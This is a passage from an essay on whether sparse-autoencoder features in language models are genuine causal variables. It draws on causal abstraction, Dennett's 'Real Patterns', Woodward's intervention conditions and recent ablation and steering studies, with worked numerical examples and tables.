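Here $L_i$ is the network after change $i$, $H_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm after the matching change, and $\tau$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's.

A small network that adds three numbers shows how this works. Its hidden layer holds two numbers:

$$u = 0.6(a+b) - 0.8c \qquad v = 0.8(a+b) + 0.6c$$

Its output is $-0.2u + 1.4v$, which always equals $a + b + c$. The proposed algorithm first calculates $P = a + b$ and then adds $c$. Neither hidden number equals $P$, but $0.6u + 0.8v$ does. The test goes as follows:

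1. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3. The activation is (−0.6, 4.2) and the output is 6.
2. Take $P$ from another sum, 4 + 4 + 5, where it is 8.
3. In the algorithm, replace $P = 3$ with $P = 8$ and keep $c = 3$. The answer is 11.
4. In the network, move the activation along the direction (0.6, 0.8) until $0.6u + 0.8v$ is 8. This means adding (3, 4), which gives (2.4, 8.2). The output is 11.

The two routes agree for this pair of sums and would agree for any other. An algorithm that adds $b$ and $c$ first also gets every sum right, so nobody could rule it out from the network's answers alone. But 1 + 2 + 3 and 2 + 1 + 3 produce the same activation in the hidden layer, although $b + c$ is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. The hidden layer therefore doesn't encode $b + c$, so an experimenter can't change that value there.

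This definition includes conditional irrelevance, because many activations can translate into the same value of $P$ and the equation requires all of them to lead to the same result. The Dallas experiment, in which replacing "Texas" with "California" produced "Sacramento", was an informal test of the same kind.

Geiger and colleagues also describe a test on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that both pairs matched or both differed. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match these steps to groups of neurons, but they could after rotating the hidden layer's space, which supports the idea that directions are better units than neurons.

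### Real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar position in his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", arguing that a pattern in data is real if it allows a shorter description than listing the data item by item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a fixed rule. Five cells can form a "glider", a shape that moves diagonally across the grid. The rule is defined only in terms of cells, but someone who tracks gliders instead of individual cells can predict the grid's behaviour with far less work, though they will occasionally be wrong when something hits a glider.

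Dennett also allowed that two people could follow different patterns in the same data without either being wrong. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts, so they see no need to worry when a larger dictionary splits one feature into several finer ones. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand, predict and change the model.

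However, finding a short description of a model's activations is easier than finding a cause of its behaviour. An SAE that describes activations with a few features has found a pattern in Dennett's sense, and it can do this even in a network with random weights. Woodward's rule is the better standard for safety work because it concerns what happens when someone changes the feature.

Dennett's trade-off between simplicity and accuracy also appears in causal abstraction. If a network misjudges one pair of objects, an algorithm that includes the mistake fits the network better than the simpler, natural algorithm does. Geiger and colleagues note that we can say the network *misrepresented* the pair only if we prefer the simpler algorithm despite its slightly worse fit.

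### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The rival addition algorithm failed because the hidden layer no longer contained the value of $a$. Suppose the layer also keeps a copy of $a$ that nothing later in the network uses. An experimenter can now calculate $b + c$ as $P - a + c$. To change $b + c$ from 5 to 9 in the sum 1 + 2 + 3, while keeping $a$ and $c$ the same, the experimenter changes $P$ from 3 to 7. The output becomes 10, as the rival predicts. The rival now passes the test, although the network still adds $a$ and $b$ first.

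Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. They make some fairly mild assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations.
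- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

In effect, the translation itself can do the algorithm's computation. It can identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network give the same answer. The problem is familiar in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that, on a loose enough definition, physical systems count as carrying out computations far too easily.

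Sutter and colleagues also showed that such translations can be learned in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible translation, in this case a small neural network, the algorithm matched Pythia language models perfectly even when the models had random weights and so couldn't do the task.

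One reply is to allow only simple translations. Linear ones came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, as one would hope if they were detecting something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Linear translations will also miss any variables that a model stores nonlinearly. Dennett's test suggests a reason to favour simplicity, since a translation as complicated as the algorithm saves no work, but it doesn't specify how much complexity is too much.

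Another reply is to test the translation on new cases. The flexible translation failed when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested it on different names. Geiger and colleagues also think generalisation and prediction are the right place to look for an answer. This reply seems stronger to me, because we learn little about how the model handles names from a translation that works only for particular ones, such as Juana and Kristi. But it is incomplete, since the flexible translations did work on new sentences with familiar names.

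### Simple translations can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear translations can be misleading, which matters for SAE features because they use fixed directions. The paper's method needs two unrelated directions, one that tells inputs apart and one that changes the output. A linear translation can join them into a single variable that seems to do both.

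One demonstration used a rule that no English speaker follows, in which a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. A small calculation shows how an edit could make a model appear to follow this rule. Suppose the first number in an activation is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", and later layers ignore it when choosing the verb. The second number is −1 for any singular subject, and the model writes "are" if this number is above zero. Copying the value along the diagonal, halfway between these two directions, from a sentence about a woman to one about a man adds (3, 3). This turns (−3, −1) into (0, 2), so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The edit produces the verb the rule predicts, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. In Pythia-1B, a slightly more flexible linear translation produced this kind of effect.

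The second demonstration is more worrying because the algorithm is plausible. To add 27 and 64, a model might record that 7 + 4 carries a one. Sutter and colleagues found what looked like this variable in Llama 3.1 8B. Replacing its value with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such edits usually worked. But when they removed the two dimensions that contained the supposed variable, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. The model apparently relied little on the variable, although later layers might have compensated for the loss.

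They suggest that an SAE could also join two unrelated directions into one feature. They haven't shown that this happens, but it is possible because the numbers that determine when a feature fires are separate from the direction that steering adds. Training encourages the two to agree, but it doesn't ensure that later layers use them for the same purpose. A "deception" feature could fire on deceptive texts and make the model lie when amplified, yet removing it when the model is already lying might change very little.

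## What counts as intervening on a feature

Adding almost any direction to an activation changes the model's output a little, so a changed output shows only that the output depends on the activation, not that the model uses that direction as a variable. To learn more, researchers need to know what else the edit changed and what other edits of the same size would have done.

### Woodward's conditions

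Philosophers reserve the word "intervention" for a change that is clean enough to support a causal conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out Woodward's four conditions for one. Suppose a doctor gives some patients a drug to find out whether it speeds recovery. Her action is an intervention on drug-taking if:

1. It alone determines who takes the drug, overriding the patients' usual reasons for taking it.
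2. It affects recovery only through the drug. This fails if treatment raises patients' hopes and the hope itself helps them recover, which is the placebo effect.
3. Nothing that led to it also affects recovery by another route. This fails if the doctor picks the healthiest patients.
4. It leaves the other causes of recovery as they were, apart from any that the drug itself changes. This fails if the treated patients also get better food.

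Steering and ablation easily meet all four conditions if the target is the whole activation, because the experimenter replaces one list of numbers with another. They may not meet them if the target is one of the model's own variables, which the feature may not match.

One requirement is that the edit alone sets the target's value. Adding a fixed amount to a feature doesn't meet this requirement, because the feature's value still depends partly on the text. Philosophers call this a soft intervention. Fixing the feature's strength or ablating it comes closer, but the model's own variable may still vary. In an earlier example, ablating feature 3 in three activations left their first numbers at 0.3, 2.3 and −1.7. If the model's variable is that first number, the ablation didn't set it to any one value. An edit can also change the feature's own strength by a different amount than intended. If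 the pattern that determines when a feature fires has a dot product of 0.8 with the feature's direction, adding 5 units along the direction raises the strength by only 4.

The condition about what led to the edit matters mostly for ablation. An experimenter can steer by the same amount on every text, but the size of an ablation depends on how strongly the feature was active on that text. A story about a swindler leads to a large ablation and also affects the output in many other ways. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the model's outputs on the same text with and without the edit, but not by comparing texts that had large ablations with texts that had small ones.

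The other two conditions require the edit to leave everything else alone, which is much harder.

### Fat-handed interventions

Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be both soft and fat-handed, and that nobody has the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from such interventions. De Boer and colleagues give the example of using a peer support group to test whether taking medication stabilises mood. The group may encourage people to take their medication, but it also offers company and worthwhile activities, which could improve their mood anyway.

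Some targets may be impossible to change separately. De Boer and colleagues suggest that depressed mood and loss of pleasure may overlap so much that any treatment for one directly affects the other. One name may also cover several targets. In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, Eronen (2024) gives the example of "impaired concentration", which patients use to describe a blank mind, intrusive thoughts or drifting off topic. A treatment that improves "concentration" could change any of these, just as a diet that raises total cholesterol could raise either LDL or HDL.

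Overlapping directions cause the same trouble in a language model. Let two features have the directions $d = (1, 0)$ and $e = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one, and their cosine is 0.6. Adding one unit of $d$ to an activation also adds 0.6 to its projection on $e$:

$$(x + d) \cdot e = x \cdot e + d \cdot e = x \cdot e + 0.6$$

If later layers read both projections, the experimenter has changed two variables. She can instead add $(1, -0.75)$, which raises the projection on $d$ by 1 and leaves the projection on $e$ unchanged. But she has to know that $e$ matters to make this correction. She also can't keep the projections on all the other features fixed at once, because a dictionary usually has far more directions than the activation has dimensions. If the directions she wants to keep fixed span the whole space, any nonzero edit changes the projection on at least one of them.

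Kästner points out in *Identifying Causes in Psychiatry* that Woodward's test applies only to variables that can in principle change independently. Mood and brain chemistry may not qualify, if low serotonin is part of depression rather than one of its causes. A feature's strength is calculated from the activation, so nobody can change it while holding the activation fixed. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the output responded to the feature or to the activation. Researchers can only compare the effects of different changes to the activation.

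### Large doses

Small overlaps between features do little harm when the intervention is small. Suppose the second feature fires only when its projection exceeds 0.5, and the projection starts at zero. Adding one unit of $d$ raises the projection to 0.1, which the threshold filters out as it does ordinary interference. Adding 25 units raises it to 2.5, and the second feature fires.

A large change along one direction can affect what a layer reads along another, even when the two are at right angles, because most current models rescale the activation before each layer reads it. For example, the activation (3, 4, 0) has length 5, so rescaling it to length one gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). If an experimenter adds 1 to the third number before rescaling, the first two become 0.59 and 0.78, which is hardly a change. If she adds 12, they fall to 0.23 and 0.31, less than half of 0.6 and 0.8, even though she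 changed only the third number.

The Golden Gate demonstration and the experiments on code set features to several times their highest observed activations, so they may have put the model in a state it had never been in.

### Zeroing, averaging and swapping

Researchers who want to remove a feature's influence can set its strength to zero, to its average over many texts, or to its value on some other text. These are different interventions and can give different answers. Suppose a feature has strength 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 2 when it is singular, and that both are equally common, so its average is 4. The model writes "are" if the strength is above 3. Here are the results for a plural sentence:

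| Edit | New strength | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | are |
| Zeroing | 0 | is |
| Averaging | 4 | are |
| Swapping in the value from a singular sentence | 2 | is |

A researcher who only replaced the feature's value with its average would conclude that the feature doesn't matter here. Zeroing gives the right answer, but it sets the feature to a strength that never occurs naturally, so in a real model the output might change because the activation is unusual. Swapping uses a value that does occur, though perhaps never with the rest of this sentence. Zeroing and averaging hardly differ for a feature that is inactive on most texts. For example, a feature that fires at strength 5 on one text in a hundred, and is inactive on the rest, has an average of 0.05.

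No single way of editing a feature is correct in general. On Woodward's account, a cause's effect is the difference in outcome between two values of the cause, in given circumstances. The claim "Removing the feature changed the verb" is therefore incomplete until the researcher says what value replaced the original.

### What to compare an edit with

The usual control is a random direction of the same length, though the effect of random edits seems to vary. *Angular Steering* (2025), which steers by rotating activations within a plane, reports that a plane made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. But in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the study's "social" measure by 6.6 percentage points at one high strength and 7.8 at another. At the lower of these strengths, the direction under test still raised the measure by 23.7 points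 relative to the random direction, and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. Without the control, some of the disturbance that any large edit causes could have been mistaken for an effect of the concept.

Showing that intervening on a feature has more effect than intervening on a random direction is a fairly weak test. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.014 for 5,000 dimensions. A random direction therefore overlaps very little with the feature, and probably little with anything else the model uses.

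Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tried harder comparisons. They built a direction meant to make the language model Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. It was the average difference between activations on paired examples, not an SAE feature, but the same controls apply to both. Its effect on their score was 4.23, and they compared it with three sets of 320 other directions:

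| Comparison directions | Effect at the 95th percentile | Number that beat 4.23 | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the tested direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Random, within the eight main directions along which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 | 8% |
| Built from the same pairs, with the two examples in each pair swapped at random | 4.12 | 4 | 25% |

The tested direction passed the first two comparisons and failed the last at the strict threshold the team had set in advance. But the four directions that outperformed it all had a cosine above 0.8 with it, so they were near-copies. To see how this can happen, suppose four pairs each have the difference (1, 0). If the experimenter reverses one of them, the sum is (2, 0), which is the original direction again once rescaled to length one. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting these cosines along with the result, which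 seems sensible, because being outperformed by a near-copy is hardly evidence against a direction.

Edits of equal length can also disturb the model by different amounts, because it may be very sensitive to one direction and barely affected by another. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the length of each edit until all the edits changed the model's word predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. For small edits, this change grows with the square of the length, so if one direction disturbs the model four times as much as another at the same length, its edit should be half as long.

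A researcher can also gradually rotate the edit away from the feature's direction. If only the part of the edit along the feature matters, an edit of the same size at 60 degrees to it should have half the effect, because cos 60° = 0.5. This is a good check on whether the experiment has found the right direction, but it can't distinguish a variable from a summary. In the last section's example, the tendency to change the subject was $3x_1 + 4x_2$. One unit along feature 3 raises this by 5, more than one unit in any other direction, and one unit at 60 degrees to the feature raises it by 2.5. These results would be the same even if one later layer read only $x_1$ and another read only $x_2$.

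Comparing an edit with random directions may also fail to reveal that the edit does two things at once. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with random ones of equal length on questions with labelled answers. The average effect on a standardised scale was 4.94 with the original answer labels, but 0.00 when the labels were reversed. It was 5.49 when the model answered directly, so the directions weren't simply favouring a label. One explanation is that they pushed towards both a meaning and a label, which cancelled out when the labels were reversed.

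An experiment meant to show that a *particular* feature matters should therefore include at least these controls:

- several random directions, matched for length and for how much they disturb unrelated text;
- directions near the feature or built in the same way, with their cosines to it;
- the reverse edit, which should have the opposite effect (in Luo and colleagues' experiment it scored −3.90);
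- outcomes that the feature should leave alone;
- the same question in another format.

### When no result can refute the claim

Suppose an experimenter amplifies a "deception" feature and the model produces gibberish. She might say that she amplified it too much and that this wasn't a proper intervention on deception. She may be right, but if she counts an edit as an intervention only when the model then lies, no experiment can disprove her claim that the feature causes deception.

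*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) analyses this problem with an imaginary conversation. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B, which both average zero. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that A will keep its usual distribution if Omar intervenes to set B to 5.

Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, and this time B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, so Sofia says she was right.

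Suppose Sofia is wrong and B causes A. In the example, setting B to 5 would then raise the average of A to 2.5. Sofia would dismiss this result too, saying that Omar had changed A. She counts an action as an intervention on B alone only if A stays the same, and then treats A staying the same as evidence that B does not cause A.

The general version of her rule looks harmless. An action counts as an intervention if it changes the target in the intended way, leaves the other relationships in the causal model intact and creates no new dependencies. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, every causal model that fits the passive observations also gets every intervention right. They then prove that any rule with the following four properties is equivalent to this circular one:

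- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has in mind.
- An action that creates new dependencies doesn't count.

Anyone who wants causal claims to be testable must give up at least one of these. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several ways to do so. One is to accept only interventions that completely cut a variable off from its usual causes, so that researchers can't explain away an awkward result as a partial change. Another is to count any action that sets B to 5 as an intervention on B, even if it also changes something else. Omar's first successful attempt to set B to 5 would then have refuted Sofia's model, although the model might be correct. A third is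 to let the verdict depend on which interventions are being considered. A fourth is to accept actions that create new dependencies, but this approach can refute only models that leave out some possible causal links.

The last option is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change. Under this rule, a study of smoking would exclude volunteers who take up hard exercise at the same time, because the exercise isn't part of the simplest way to start smoking. This is close to what people usually mean by a fair experiment, but someone has to decide what "simplest" means.

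How we measure simplicity can decide whether a feature counts as a cause. The last section gave three ways to raise feature 3 by 3 units. Steering moves the activation by a distance of 3, while the two changes in the text move it by 5 and 3.75. If the simplest edit is the shortest, only steering counts as an intervention, and the feature has a definite effect on lying, +1.2. If the simplest edit is the one that changes the fewest numbers, the two changes in the text are tied, and the feature has no definite effect because one gives +10 and the other −3.75. Jørgensen and colleagues give their own example, in which a causal model holds under one measure of simplicity and fails under another.

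The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Woodward's conditions against a related charge of circularity. The conditions use causal language, since they mention other causes and other routes, but they don't require the researcher to know already whether the drug causes recovery. This defence works if she can learn about the other causes independently. Interpretability researchers are much better placed to do that than Omar, because they know that later layers can't affect earlier ones on the same token, and they know exactly what numbers they added. But they don't know which combinations of those numbers are variables. They can at least prevent the circular excuse by fixing the doses, texts and measures of success before they see any results, as Luo and colleagues did.

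### A control handle or a causal variable

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a well-controlled steering experiment finds only a control handle, a direction that researchers can use to change the model's behaviour. Saying that the model represents honesty, or has a "refusal variable", makes the further claim that the direction matches one of the model's own variables. Steering alone doesn't establish this, because a direction can change behaviour without being part of how the model normally produces it, just as a magnet can move a compass needle without being part of how the compass finds north.

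Joshi and colleagues give three reasons why a direction that can steer a model might not be a variable in the model's computation. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, or the edit may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. They also warn that even if changing a feature is enough to produce a behaviour, the feature may not be necessary for it. For example, a model that can be steered into refusing a request may have other ways of reaching a refusal. Ablation is a useful second test, though it can miss a variable if the rest of the model compensates for its removal.

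Researchers often blur the distinction in print. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They caution that a word such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a deliberate causal claim.

Realists can reply that the evidence that a feature is a cause can come from several experiments together. Suppose one edit increases a proposed deception variable by 1 and secrecy by 0.6, and another increases deception by 1 and flattery by 0.6. If both make lying more likely by the same amount, deception is the obvious explanation, because otherwise secrecy and flattery would have to have equal effects by coincidence. Each further edit with different side effects but the same result makes coincidence less likely. Joshi and colleagues largely agree, and would accept a direction as a variable on evidence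 that it works in new settings, that its effects are specific, and that edits to it combine with the model's other computations as a causal model predicts.

I find this reply convincing, but it requires more varied interventions than most studies use. Steering a feature up, steering it down and ablating it all change the same mixture of quantities, so repeating them won't separate the effect of deception from that of secrecy. Convergence requires changing the same variable in different ways, such as rewriting the text, swapping in values from other prompts, or editing neurons instead of features. The Dallas studies come closest, because they include edits to groups of features in one model and groups of neurons in another.

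## What removing or amplifying single features shows

Most of the experiments described so far used a few features chosen because they gave clear results. Studies published in 2026 removed or amplified many more features and compared them with controls.

*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that many features might have no effect on a model's output. Menon and colleagues trained small language models on artificial languages, one of which consisted of arithmetic expressions. In that language, one feature fired exactly when a sequence needed one more expression to be complete. If this feature controlled when the model stopped, fixing it at its maximum should have made the model stop early. But when a sequence needed eight more expressions, the model still produced eight, whether they set the feature to its maximum,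 to zero or to a large negative value. When they changed the SAE's training to reward predictable effects on the output, they did find some features that controlled which kind of word came next. The models had only two layers, so it was unclear whether features in real language models would have as little effect.

### Features for single words

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to one word, such as "Manhattan" or "triangle", because their labels are easy to check. For the removal experiments, they chose features whose directions closely matched the vector the model first assigns to a single token. They removed each feature wherever it fired in about 4,000 short passages of web text and measured the change in the score the model gave that word as the next word. The model converts these scores into probabilities,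 so a drop of 0.37 makes a word about 31 percent less likely relative to any word whose score stays the same.

As controls, they ablated features from the same dictionary with a similar average strength that weren't tied to a single word. They ran the comparison at every layer of five models, some of them with two sets of SAEs, which gave 208 tests. In 178 of these, the word's score fell significantly more than with the controls.

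Most of the effects were small, though. In six of the seven sets of SAEs, the median fall was between 0.002 and 0.027, which makes the word at most 3 percent less likely relative to the others. It was large only in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.37. The effects were also larger in later layers. With one set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Ablations in early layers mainly disrupted the layers after them.

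The choice of outcome may partly explain the weak effects in early layers. A feature that identifies the current word as "Manhattan" might help the model write "skyline" next without making a second "Manhattan" more likely. Cho and colleagues measured only the score for "Manhattan", so they would have missed this effect.

Another worry is that removing almost any direction that resembles a word's code might lower that word's score. Cho and colleagues checked this at nine layers by removing the other features whose directions were closest to the same code. Removing the single-word features had significantly larger effects at eight of the nine layers. But the dictionaries contained few close matches, and removing even imperfect ones could have large effects. At layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the single-word features lowered the score by 1.91 on average, and removing the nearest alternatives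 lowered it by 1.32. Much of the effect at that layer may therefore come from the direction's resemblance to the code.

These results favour the realist view, since later layers seem to use information about particular words along these directions. But a word's identity is the variable that a language model is most certain to have, because it receives the word as input. So these results provide little evidence about whether a feature labelled "deception" has a similar role.

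### The same word in different dictionaries

If a feature is one of the model's own variables, it should matter about equally no matter which SAE finds it, because the model is the same. Cho and colleagues tested this too, and the results were much less favourable to realists.

They measured how easily the rest of the activation could make up for a missing feature. They treated the activation at an intermediate layer as if it were the model's last, ranked all the words by score, and checked whether the feature's word kept roughly the same rank after they removed the feature. For example, a word that had ranked 40th had to stay in the top 80. With Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, 96 to 98 percent of features passed, which suggests that other parts of the activation carried the same information. With most of the other SAEs, only 62 to 71 percent passed.

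This difference could come from the models rather than the SAEs. The Llama Scope SAEs were for Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on Llama, while the SAEs they were compared with were for Gemma models, although the abstract describes the comparison as between SAEs on the same base model. The "redundant" Llama features also had the largest effect on the final score, so a feature that is redundant at one layer can still be important.

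A fairer comparison uses two sets of SAEs for the same model, Gemma-3-1B. One set comes from Gemma Scope. The other uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Layers where ablation lowered the word's score more than the controls did | 9 of 26 | 18 of 25 |
| Median change in the word's score | −0.003 | −0.027 |
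| Features whose word kept a similar rank | 91% | 68% |

The same comparison on Gemma-2-2B showed little difference between the two kinds of SAE, with significant effects at all 26 layers for Gemma Scope and at 24 of 25 for BatchTopK. The effect on an individual word could still differ greatly. At layer 22, both had a feature for "al", as in "et al.", and ablating it lowered the word's score by 0.38 with Gemma Scope and by 2.72 with BatchTopK. The two agreed much more closely on tokens from code and mathematics, such as "operatorname", than on common function words.

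Even a single setting of the SAE can change how important its features seem. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Cho and colleagues compared TopK SAEs that had the same number of features but allowed different numbers to fire at once:

| Features allowed to fire at once | Average change in the word's score after ablating one |
|---|---|
| 25 | −0.152 |
| 50 | −0.094 |
| 75 | −0.060 |
| 100 | −0.036 |

The language model is the same in all four rows. The results differ probably because an SAE with more active features divides the same content among more of them. Suppose an activation contains 6 units along the direction for "al". One SAE might assign all 6 to a single feature, while another assigns 2 units each to three features with similar directions. Ablating one feature removes 6 units in the first case and 2 in the second. However, a similar test found no trend in SAEs that give each feature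 its own threshold.

A realist can still say that the model has a variable for "al" and that some dictionaries split it up. In that case, the feature is only the share of the variable that one SAE happened to assign to it, so a small ablation effect doesn't show that the model makes little use of the word. This supports the summary view of individual features, even if the variable exists.

### The same feature in different texts

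Cho and colleagues averaged each feature's effect over all the places where it fired, which could hide large differences between texts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied those differences in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They used three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 features, all trained on activations after the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

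The researchers distinguished features associated with facts, such as a city's country, from features associated with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. To find the operation features, they gave the model four tasks that it had to solve from instructions or examples in the prompt. In one task, the prompt might show that "produce" and "smell" together go with the label "find", and the model then had to give that label when the two words appeared among others. The researchers kept features that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples the model got right, and also checked that this held across most sets of prompts.

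They first tested whether these features mattered as a group. On the label task, they selected nine features from the TopK dictionary. Removing all nine at the last token cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent. Accuracy started at 100 percent because they used only examples the model had answered correctly. They repeated this 20 times with nine other features of similar strength that fired about as often, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent. The selected features also did more damage than the controls in the other 11 combinations of task and SAE, although the smallest fall was only 4.3 percentage points. The model depends on something these groups contain, but removing a group can't show whether each member matters.

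For the main experiment, Hoang and colleagues removed one feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts per feature. Each removal gave a list $\Delta$ of the changes in score for every token in the vocabulary. They compared the model's output from the SAE's reconstruction with and without the feature, so reconstruction error couldn't account for the difference. They then measured how well the lists from $n$ contexts agreed, using the average cosine between them:

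$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_k}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert \, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert}$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the scores in the same proportions every time. If removing a "France" feature lowered the score for "France" by 3 in every prompt and changed nothing else, $C$ would be 1. For a copying feature, the result could be very different. Suppose removing it lowers the score of whichever word the model should copy:

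| Word to copy | Change for "apple" | Change for "car" | Change for "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Average of the three prompts | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here every cosine is zero, so $C$ is zero, even though the feature does the same job in each prompt.

Of the 239 real features selected from the four tasks, only three had effects in one shared direction. Another three had effects that stayed within a few directions, and 74 had effects that scattered widely. The remaining 159 didn't fit any of the patterns the researchers tested for, and the researchers warn against extending their conclusions to those features.

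Features associated with a city's country had somewhat more orderly effects. Depending on the SAE, between 14 and 36 percent of those with enough data had effects that stayed within a few directions or varied in only a few ways around an average. But only 25 out of 10,632 had effects that shared a single direction.

Similarly, a latent variable in psychology can explain differences between people without describing what happens within any of them. A copying feature can distinguish prompts that involve copying from prompts that don't, yet have a different effect in each prompt. In the table, the average effect is to lower all three words by 1, which doesn't happen in any of the three prompts.

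The results count against the simple common-cause model of a feature, in which a given change in the feature changes each effect by a fixed amount. They don't rule out realism, because "copy the word that came next last time" could be one of the language model's own variables and still have effects that vary from prompt to prompt. Realists would then have to describe how the effects depend on the prompt and test that description on new prompts.

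The scattered effects of the country features are harder for realists to explain, since a "France" feature has no obvious reason to act differently each time. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing it might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on what kind of word fits. The measure is also demanding, because it includes the scores for thousands of unrelated words. They did not compare texts on which a feature was equally strong, which would test more directly whether it is a composite. All of these results come from one layer of one fairly small model.

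### Features labelled "reasoning"

Researchers have also looked for features that represent reasoning. They usually select features that are much stronger on texts in which a model works through a problem than on ordinary texts. But reasoning texts also contain many phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature could be selected even if it responds only to those phrases.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why an SAE might capture such phrases rather than the reasoning itself. Suppose the activation for a piece of reasoning has two parts of equal length. One is a cue, such as "wait", which adds 1 unit along a single direction. The other is the rest of the reasoning, which varies so much between texts that it is spread over 100 directions, adding 0.1 along each. The SAE's penalty on total strength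 lowers each strength by $\lambda/2$, as when it reduced 5 to 4.5 in the first numerical example, and sets any strength smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. If $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue's strength falls to 0.8 and the other 100 strengths fall to zero. This assumes a perfect dictionary and directions at right angles, so it shows only how the problem could arise.

Ma and colleagues tested whether this happens, using the 100 features most strongly associated with reasoning in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text without reasoning. This significantly increased the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features, depending on the combination. Those percentages include features with only weak effects. The team also tried several ways of inserting the tokens and classed each feature by its strongest result, which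 makes a positive result more likely.

They then examined 248 features that had passed this test. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each feature responded to and to write texts meant to show that the feature wasn't responding to reasoning. Some of these texts contained no reasoning but activated the feature, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine that began with "Okay". Others restated reasoning in different words and left the feature almost inactive. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature.

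This is strong evidence against the label "reasoning", but much weaker evidence on whether the features are causes. A feature that fires on "let's break this down" could still be a variable the model uses to organise its answer. The standard was also strict, since a feature had to be completely unaffected by style. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread across many features, without any single feature tracking it.

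The team tested what the features do only in a small steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B. They amplified three of the features, one at a time, and gave the model two sets of difficult questions, one in mathematics and one in science. The abstract says performance hardly changed, but accuracy on the science questions fell from 37.9 to 13.6 percent with one feature and to 20.2 percent with another. The team didn't try random directions of the same size, so the fall might be due to the size of the edits rather than to these particular features.

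### Strong features and random features

Another way to look for causes is to test whether removing the strongest features does more damage than removing random ones. Rodrigues and Kang (2026) tried this in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* on a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. The network has 27 million parameters and is not a language model.

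They removed either the 50 features with the highest strengths or 50 chosen at random. The table shows the percentage-point changes in correctly filled Sudoku cells and valid maze paths.

| | Strongest 50 features | Random 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| Sudoku, network trained with a fuller learning signal | −29.64 | −29.63 |

No difference between the two columns was statistically significant. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network's computation is spread across its internal states and doesn't depend on a small set of important features.

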